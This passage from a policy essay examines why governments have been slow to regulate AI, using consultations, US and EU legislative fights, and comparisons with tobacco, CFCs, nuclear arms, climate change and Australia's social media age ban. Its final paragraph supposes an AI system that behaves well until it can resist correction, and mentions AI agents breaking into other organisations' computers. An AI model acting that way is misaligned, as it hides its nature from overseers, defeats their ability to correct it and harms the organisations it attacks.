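Governments also ask the public for advice directly. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined three consultations on AI: Australia's on responsible AI (2023), Colombia's on a national AI plan (2024) and the United States' on openly available models (2024). They chose countries that publish the comments they receive. They listed each consultation's respondents, grouped them by how they described themselves, and looked at how the government had publicised the consultation, what background it had provided and whether there was evidence that it had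 used the comments.

| Country | Length of consultation | Responses | Per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Nine weeks | 510 | About 19 |
| Colombia | Nine days | 73 | About 1 |
| United States | Five weeks | 326 | About 1 |

Individuals sent more comments than firms and trade associations did, by 74 percent to 12 percent in the United States and by 36 percent to 30 percent among the published Australian comments. In Colombia, most respondents were academics. The American notice contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, which would discourage almost anyone who didn't answer such notices as part of their job.

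Aaronson and Moreno then placed each government on a scale that runs from informing the public to letting it decide. All three governments informed people, consulted them and acknowledged the answers, but none qualified as "responsive". Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed, without changing the draft's structure or content. An American official said his agency had "listened to concerns" but did not say what they were. Australia came closest. It produced a report that matched concerns to planned measures, and it set up a temporary group of expert advisers.

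The verdict is partly about how well governments documented public comments, which doesn't show whether they followed them. Anonymous commenters in the United States strongly favoured open models, and the agency's July 2024 report advised against restricting those models for the time being, as the commenters wanted, although the comments may have had no influence. Later events in Australia support the harsher judgement that the government ignored the public. It proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in September 2024 and dropped them in December 2025, although Australia is one of the countries most worried about AI.

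The few hundred people who answer a consultation don't represent the public. Hardly anyone would have known they could take part, so low turnout may not mean that people didn't care.

### Whether companies won when few were watching

The record allows a crude test of Culpepper's theory. In the table, "attention" means how widely the press and politicians discussed a decision at the time, and "result" means how the companies that wanted lighter rules fared.

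| Decision | Attention | Result for those companies |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | High | Won |
| House vote for the ten-year ban, May 2025 | Low | Won |
| Senate vote to remove it, July 2025 | High | Lost |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Medium | Mixed |
| Attempt to use the defence bill, late 2025 | High | Lost |
| Executive order on state laws, December 2025 | High | Mostly won |
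| Rewriting of the RAISE Act, December 2025 | Low | Mostly won |
| Colorado's new law, May 2026 | Low | Mostly won |
| EU postponement, June 2026 | Low | Mostly won |
| Britain's missing bill, 2024–2026 | Low | Won by default |

Leaving out the mixed result, companies won all five quiet decisions and two of the four noisy ones. If attention made no difference, two defeats scattered at random among nine decisions would both land in the noisy four with probability

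(4 × 3) ÷ (9 × 8) = 1/6, or about 17 percent

The pattern weakly fits Culpepper's prediction, but chance could easily produce it. Its strength also depends on how one scores the doubtful cases. If the EU's decision counts as a defeat for business, because the rules for general-purpose models survived, the probability of a pattern at least this strong arising by chance rises to about 40 percent. If SB 1047 counts as quiet, because most voters weren't following it even though newspapers were, that probability falls to 8 percent.

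Nine decisions are a small sample, and they are not independent. New York copied California, the defence bill revived an idea from the budget bill, and the executive order followed because both attempts had failed. Anyone who scores how much public attention each decision received already knows the outcome, and may therefore remember the defeats as having drawn more attention than they did. A fairer study would count news stories published before each decision and include hundreds of ordinary state bills, most of them unknown outside their state. Even that study would miss bills that no legislator dared to introduce.

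The ten-year ban is better evidence than the count, because the provision hardly changed between the House's narrow approval and the Senate's near-unanimous rejection. Attention to it did change within those six weeks, but mostly among governors, attorneys general and campaigners who were defending state power or children's safety. The general public may have contributed little beyond polls that those groups could quote.

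SB 1047 remains hard to reconcile with Culpepper's argument that business has more power when an issue gets little public attention, because companies won a highly publicized dispute. Newsom, who vetoed the bill, could not run for governor again, so voters had little means of punishing him. He also had to weigh their opinion against the interests of an industry that pays a large share of the state's taxes.

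### Rivalry with China

Trump says he refuses a slowdown because the United States must stay ahead of China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thinks this is one reason major safety legislation is unlikely before a serious incident. Trump's conduct partly fits his explanation. The accord and the deadline for hiring auditors did little to slow AI development, whereas he rejected a slowdown even when the companies he would have slowed were asking for one. That refusal is hard to explain if officials simply do what AI companies want, though Trump also listened to Nvidia and other firms that had not asked for a slowdown.

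Chip exports don't fit the rivalry explanation well. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Still, a government that put the race above everything else would be unlikely to sell its rival the most important equipment.

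Rivalry with China is an even weaker explanation for what happened in the states. Colorado's original law dealt largely with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Relaxing it does not help an American laboratory train a better model than a Chinese one, yet the administration challenged the law in court.

### Ordinary delay

Congress is slow to pass most laws, including those on AI. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Later that month, News From The States (*'Dumbfounds us all'*, 2026) expected at most a weak measure on electricity costs before the election. Both of the industry's defeats in the table also came when it needed Congress to pass something, so they may reflect the difficulty of getting a law through Congress as much as the power of public attention.

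Congress can move faster when AI companies don't object. The Take It Down Act, which makes websites remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes, became law in May 2025, 11 months after two senators introduced it. Meta and Google supported it, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The EU banned apps that create fake nude images of people in the same set of changes that postponed its rules for high-risk AI. Both measures address a harm that anyone can picture and cost the leading developers very little, so these cases can't show how much each factor helped them pass.

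Disagreement among experts probably affected AI legislation in California. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, while the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng opposed it. Li then helped lead the panel that Newsom appointed, which recommended disclosure in June 2025. SB 53 followed three months later. Legislators can act soon after experts agree, at least on mild measures.

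Public worry may also matter less than these explanations imply. South Koreans are unusually calm about AI, yet their parliament passed a broad AI law in December 2024. The law took effect in January 2026, but the government is waiting at least a year before imposing fines.

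## How long earlier technologies waited for regulation

Whether the response to AI is slow depends on the comparison. Governments took four years to act on one earlier danger and more than 40 to act on another. In the table, the wait runs from the first credible warning to the year the first strong binding rule took effect. A rule counts as strong if it made companies or governments give up something valuable, such as a product, a main way of selling it or weapons they had already built.

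| Danger | First credible warning | First strong binding rule | Adopted | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, US | 1950 | Ban on television and radio advertising | 1970 | 1971 | 21 years |
| CFCs in spray cans, US | 1974 | Ban on most uses | 1978 | 1978 | 4 years |
| CFCs, worldwide | 1974 | Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 1989 | 15 years |
| Nuclear arms race | 1945 | Treaty abolishing a class of missiles | 1987 | 1988 | 43 years |
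| Climate change | 1979 | Kyoto Protocol | 1997 | 2005 | 26 years |
| Social media and children | 2011 | Australia's minimum age of 16 | 2024 | 2025 | 14 years |

Several of these dates are debatable. The nuclear wait falls to 18 years if the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests counts as strong regulation, and the climate wait falls to 12 if Norway's 1991 carbon tax counts. The social media wait starts when the American Academy of Pediatrics warned of cyberbullying and "Facebook depression". A sceptic might start it in 2017, when the psychologist Jean Twenge linked teenagers' screen time to rising depression.

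### Tobacco

In 1950, researchers in Britain and the United States reported that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. Three years later, American scientists produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar. The heads of the main tobacco companies met in New York that December and hired a public relations firm.

On January 4, 1954, 14 companies and trade associations published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, with an estimated 43 million readers, according to *TIRC Announced*, a summary drawn from a later lawsuit. They cast doubt on experiments linking smoking to cancer in mice and promised to pay for research into smoking and health. *The perils of ignoring history* (2009) describes what followed as decades of deceit that cost millions of lives. The companies only had to keep the safety of cigarettes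 in question, not prove it, and an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product".

Smokers had reason to welcome the doubt, because nicotine is addictive and quitting is unpleasant. Americans smoked less in 1953 and 1954, then smoked more again, often choosing filter cigarettes they thought were safer. The share who told Gallup that smoking was a cause of lung cancer rose from about 41 percent in 1954 to 71 percent in 1969. About 42 percent of adults still smoked in 1965. Many people therefore believed the warning and kept smoking, but addiction explains this at least as well as consumer culture does.

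The US Surgeon General confirmed in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Congress responded in 1965 with a law that put a mild warning on cigarette packets and, for several years, stopped the states and federal regulators from requiring warnings in advertisements. AI companies have sought a similar arrangement, in which weak national rules would replace stronger state ones.

John Banzhaf, a lawyer, ended the delay almost by accident. In 1967 he persuaded the broadcasting regulator to make stations that ran cigarette advertisements also air free health warnings. Smoking per person fell over the next three years. Television was the tobacco companies' best way of advertising, but with the warnings it had begun to lose them customers. They then offered to stop advertising there, since a ban would also end most of the warnings.

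### CFCs in spray cans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and pushed hairspray and deodorant out of the can. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) recount in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that CFC manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and that a trade magazine printed a suggestion that the two chemists were Soviet agents. DuPont, the largest producer, argued that the government could safely wait two or three years for more research. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) write in *There's Money in the Air* that the company also promised to stop making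 CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health.

American shoppers turned away from aerosols before the government acted. World use of CFCs had been growing by about 10 percent a year, but it fell by about 15 percent between 1974 and 1975, all of it in the United States (Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*). A US Environmental Protection Agency press release, *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), put CFC releases from aerosols at 511 million pounds in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a drop of 41 percent before the ban began.

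Some of the drop came from companies that changed the propellant, so the drop overstates how many people gave up a product. The maker of Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs, and competitors followed. These firms sold directly to the public and could advertise their sprays as harmless to ozone, whereas DuPont sold the CFCs themselves. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that the switch put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk.

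In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences reported that limits on chlorofluorocarbons would probably be necessary, but that waiting two years would change the eventual loss of ozone by no more than a sixth of one percent. Federal agencies still began announcing bans within a month.

People gave up very little when they stopped using CFC sprays. Other propellants were cheaper, although more flammable, and the government expected consumers to save $58 million to $240 million, according to the notice from CPSC, the product safety regulator. The episode is good evidence that people in a consumer society will act on a remote and invisible danger. But they kept their refrigerators and air conditioners, which also contained CFCs, so it only weakly supports the idea that they will sacrifice anything they value.

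The events that followed resemble Downs's issue-attention cycle. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise a lobby against them, but Maxwell and Briscoe judge that public interest had faded so far that the industry hardly needed one. New estimates also made the danger look smaller. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes, and by the mid-1980s growth in other uses had more than offset the fall in aerosol use.

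Two events ended this second delay. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and pictures of the "ozone hole" alarmed people more than a downward trend had. In 1986 DuPont backed international limits. It made little money from CFCs, and the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, but only if governments forced customers to buy them. The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, required countries to halve CFC production by the end of the century. By 2017 the world had phased out 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty controls.

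Business incentives first slowed the response to CFCs and then sped it up. Dialogue Earth argues that progress on alternatives had been making regulation easier since long before the treaty. But DuPont had stopped its research on alternatives when regulation looked unlikely, so the threat of regulation also helped produce them.

Europeans heard the same warning but reacted later. Most of their governments still allowed CFC sprays after the United States banned them, although European firms were already exporting CFC-free sprays there. Both places had comfortable consumers and chemical companies that objected, so neither factor explains why Europe reacted later.

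### The nuclear freeze

Consumer products can hardly explain why governments took so long to limit nuclear weapons. In June 1945, scientists working on the American bomb warned their government that using it on Japan would start an arms race. Governments ordered the weapons, and companies built them under contract. Contractors had reason to lobby for more, but rivalry with the Soviet Union would have given the United States a powerful motive to build them even without lobbying.

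In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea was simple enough to put to a vote. In the autumn of 1982, a few months after the huge march in New York, ten states held referendums on a freeze, and voters in nine of them approved it. In polls, about 70 percent of Americans supported a freeze, even though they had as much television and advertising as anyone in the world and the danger was of the kind that Anders thought people could not imagine.

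The movement never achieved a freeze. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution supporting one, but three weeks later it approved money for a new long-range missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that October. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against a candidate who supported it.

Historians disagree about whether the movement changed policy in other ways. Lawrence Wittner credits it, along with protests in Western Europe, with pushing a hostile administration into arms control. Jeffrey Knopf, in a 1998 book, also found that protest helped persuade Reagan to negotiate. David Meyer, however, argues in his 1990 history of the movement that politicians drew people away from it by adopting the language of arms control without accepting its demand, which is close to the absorbed opposition Marcuse described.

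Others credit Reagan's military build-up or Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in the Soviet Union in 1985, when the movement was already shrinking. Beth Fischer argued in 1997 that Reagan had changed course more than a year before Gorbachev took power, largely because he feared an accidental war. In December 1987 the two leaders agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

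Protest alone probably did not produce the treaty. Reagan proposed abolishing some of these missiles in 1981, while Europeans were marching against them, but the Soviet Union refused for years. Protest probably influenced when the American government offered to negotiate more than what the Soviet Union would accept. Campaigners for a slowdown in AI face a similar difficulty, because persuading the American government would not by itself persuade China's.

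### Living in Denial

Some people know about a danger and neither protest nor deny it. The American sociologist Kari Norgaard studied such people in a Norwegian town, which she called Bygdaby, during the unusually warm winter of 2000–2001. Snow arrived late, the ski slope had to open with artificial snow, and the ice on the lake was too thin for fishing. People remarked on the strange weather, often mentioned climate change, and then changed the subject. Norgaard interviewed residents, attended meetings and read the local newspapers. In *Living in Denial* (2011), she reported that people accepted the science but kept it out of daily life.

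She explained this by what people expected of each other. Thinking about climate change made residents feel afraid, helpless and guilty. The guilt was awkward because they saw themselves as modest people who lived close to nature, while Norway's prosperity came from oil and gas. The town also had unwritten rules about which feelings and subjects suited each occasion. Adults were supposed to stay calm, teachers to give pupils hope, and political meetings to deal with local problems, so anyone who talked seriously about the climate spoiled the conversation.

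When the subject did come up, people used stock remarks to make it easier to bear, such as that Norway is a small country or that Americans pollute far more. Each time people avoided the subject, avoiding it seemed more normal. Norgaard called this "socially organized denial" because people maintained it together. One resident told her that "people want to protect themselves a little bit".

Bygdaby's residents differ from the students in the smoke experiment, who were unsure whether there was a fire. They also differ from Postman's television viewers, because entertainment did little to keep the residents passive. Their comfort mattered mainly because they felt guilty about it.

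Norgaard studied only one town in one winter, and some residents may have kept quiet because they sensibly thought that Bygdaby could do nothing about the climate. A much larger study supports part of her account. Peter Andre and colleagues reported in 2024 that 69 percent of people surveyed across 125 countries said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change, but respondents guessed that only 43 percent of their compatriots would. People who seldom discuss a worry are likely to underestimate how many others share it.

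Norway's policies show that a government can act on climate change even when people say little about it in private. The country began taxing carbon dioxide in 1991, ten years before Norgaard's fieldwork. It later used tax breaks to make electric cars cheap, and by 2024 nearly nine in ten new cars sold there were fully electric. But over the same decades it kept producing large amounts of oil and gas, its most profitable export, mostly through a company in which the state is the main owner.

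International limits on greenhouse gases took longer. An American scientific panel estimated in 1979 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C. Oil and coal companies later campaigned against binding limits, and most consumers kept burning fuel. The Kyoto Protocol took effect only in 2005, after Russia ratified it, and the United States never ratified it. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) contrasts the US Senate's unanimous approval of the ozone treaty with its 95–0 vote against a climate treaty like Kyoto. It attributes the difference largely to each treaty's expected costs and benefits for the United States. Business power may have influenced how senators saw those costs, but replacing fossil fuels was a far bigger job than replacing CFCs.

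### Social media and children

Social media companies had long set a minimum age of 13 but did little to enforce it. In early 2025, the Australian regulator, eSafety, reported on eight services and found that many of them only asked new users their age (Medianet (2025)). Parents worried, but refusing a child an account risked leaving her out of her friends' conversations.

Australia ended the delay without waiting for scientists to agree. In 2024 parents' groups and News Corp's newspapers campaigned for an age limit on social media, and Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* persuaded several politicians. By November, 77 percent of Australians supported a ban in a YouGov poll, and Parliament passed one in just over a week. News Corp competes with social media for advertising, so businesses had a financial interest on both sides. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media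 Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) notes that the evidence of harm was mostly correlational and often weak. Since December 10, 2025, ten large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, but children and parents face no penalty.

The law's early effects have been small. The regulator, eSafety, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 just before it took effect and again about three months later (*Early days, early insights*, 2026). The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. In the second survey, 81.5 percent had used such a platform in the past four weeks, with or without an account of their own (EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026)).

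Children could get round the rule easily. Among those who still had an account, half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37 percent said they had listed their age as 16 or over, and 18 percent said the platform had guessed their age wrongly. Few had used a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, or asked a parent for help.

Barnes and colleagues used a stricter method. They compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over, who should be alike except that the law covers only the younger ones. A jump in social media use at 16 would suggest that the law was working, and they found no clear evidence of one among 408 participants. But they designed the study to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so it could easily have missed a gap of 10 or 15.

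The study's simpler figures are slightly more encouraging. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds while it rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the older one, the law cut their daily use by 18 percentage points. That assumption is generous, and use among 12- and 13-year-olds hardly changed. The BMJ Group, which published the study, notes that the sample was concentrated in New South Wales and that teenagers reported their own use.

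The government responded by announcing in June 2026 that it would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million, although platforms had by then removed more than 5 million accounts, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). Australia has only about 2 million children aged 10 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts. On the law's first anniversary, AAP's *TikTok first to be fined under social media age ban* (2026) reported that TikTok had been fined A$364,000 for allegedly withholding documents. More than four in five under-age users could still get into their accounts. In Reuters' *Australia says strong-arming social media firms is starting to work* (2026), the minister in charge said tougher penalties had made companies lock out more teenagers, but she has an obvious interest in saying so.

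The share of children who thought that most people their age used social media fell from 85 to 74 percent in three months, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. These changes matter more for AI than the number of accounts. A child who leaves social media loses much less of her friends' company if everyone else leaves too. A rule can therefore free people from a habit they would not have given up individually, even when many of them disobey it.

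### The danger of choosing cases by outcome

Tobacco and CFCs are not a fair sample of technologies that drew warnings, because writers remember tobacco for its long and deadly delay and CFCs because the world fixed the problem. Suppose that scientists warned of ten dangers 75 years ago, and governments regulated five of them after 4 years, three after 30 years and two not at all. The average wait would be at least 48 years for the five slow cases and about 14 years for the eight dangers that were eventually regulated, while the median for all ten would be 17 years.

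Quick responses are easy to overlook. The drug thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, came off the West German market in November 1961, and within a year the United States had passed a law requiring stricter proof that medicines work. Some warnings also turn out to be wrong, in which case a government made no mistake by waiting. Collections of famous disasters leave out both quick responses and false warnings, which encourages sleepwalk bias.

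The safest comparisons are between places that faced the same danger at the same time, as in Crenson's study of air pollution in two steel cities. In this table, that comparison is between America and Europe on CFCs. Among the other cases, the longest wait involved weapons that governments themselves wanted, so the strength of the industry doesn't fully explain the delays. Six rows are too few to separate the effect of business power from the effects of the cost of a rule, the quality of the evidence and the need for rival countries to agree.

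### How advanced AI differs

Whether the wait for AI regulation has been long depends on when the count starts. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and that people would need to keep it under control. The wait is 61 years counting from then, but about three and a half counting from the 2023 statement on extinction, slightly less than Americans waited for the ban on CFC sprays.

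If a company releases a stronger model every six months, it will release eight during a four-year wait like the one for CFC sprays, and 42 during a 21-year wait like the one for tobacco. The National Academy of Sciences could calculate that two more years of CFCs would do little extra damage, because ozone loss built up slowly and it knew roughly how much gas the industry made, but nobody can make the same calculation for AI. A law with a long delay before it takes effect, like the 18 months in the SAFE AI Act, could come into force after companies have replaced the models it was written for.

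AI is also harder to give up than CFC spray cans, because many of its uses have no close substitute that avoids the danger. Unlike cigarettes, it can improve people's lives in ways they would defend on reflection. A boycott like the one against ChatGPT would probably not shrink the AI market the way American shoppers shrank the market for CFCs.

A company in DuPont's position could still change the politics of AI. If one developer were much better than its rivals at meeting a safety standard, it could profit from a law requiring everyone to meet it. Enforcement might also be easier than with social media, where Australia has to rely on platforms to check the ages of millions of children. The American ban on CFC sprays worked partly because only five companies made the gas in bulk, and few companies can afford to train the most capable AI models.

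In these cases people learned most reliably from early harm, and AI may cause less of it in time for them to respond. Smoking killed people for decades without threatening society as a whole, and the ozone hole appeared while countries could still reverse the damage. Governments got a similar warning in 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. If future failures also start small, people can learn from them as they did from thalidomide. A system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction would give no such warning, and people cannot judge how likely such a system is from the history of cigarettes and CFCs.
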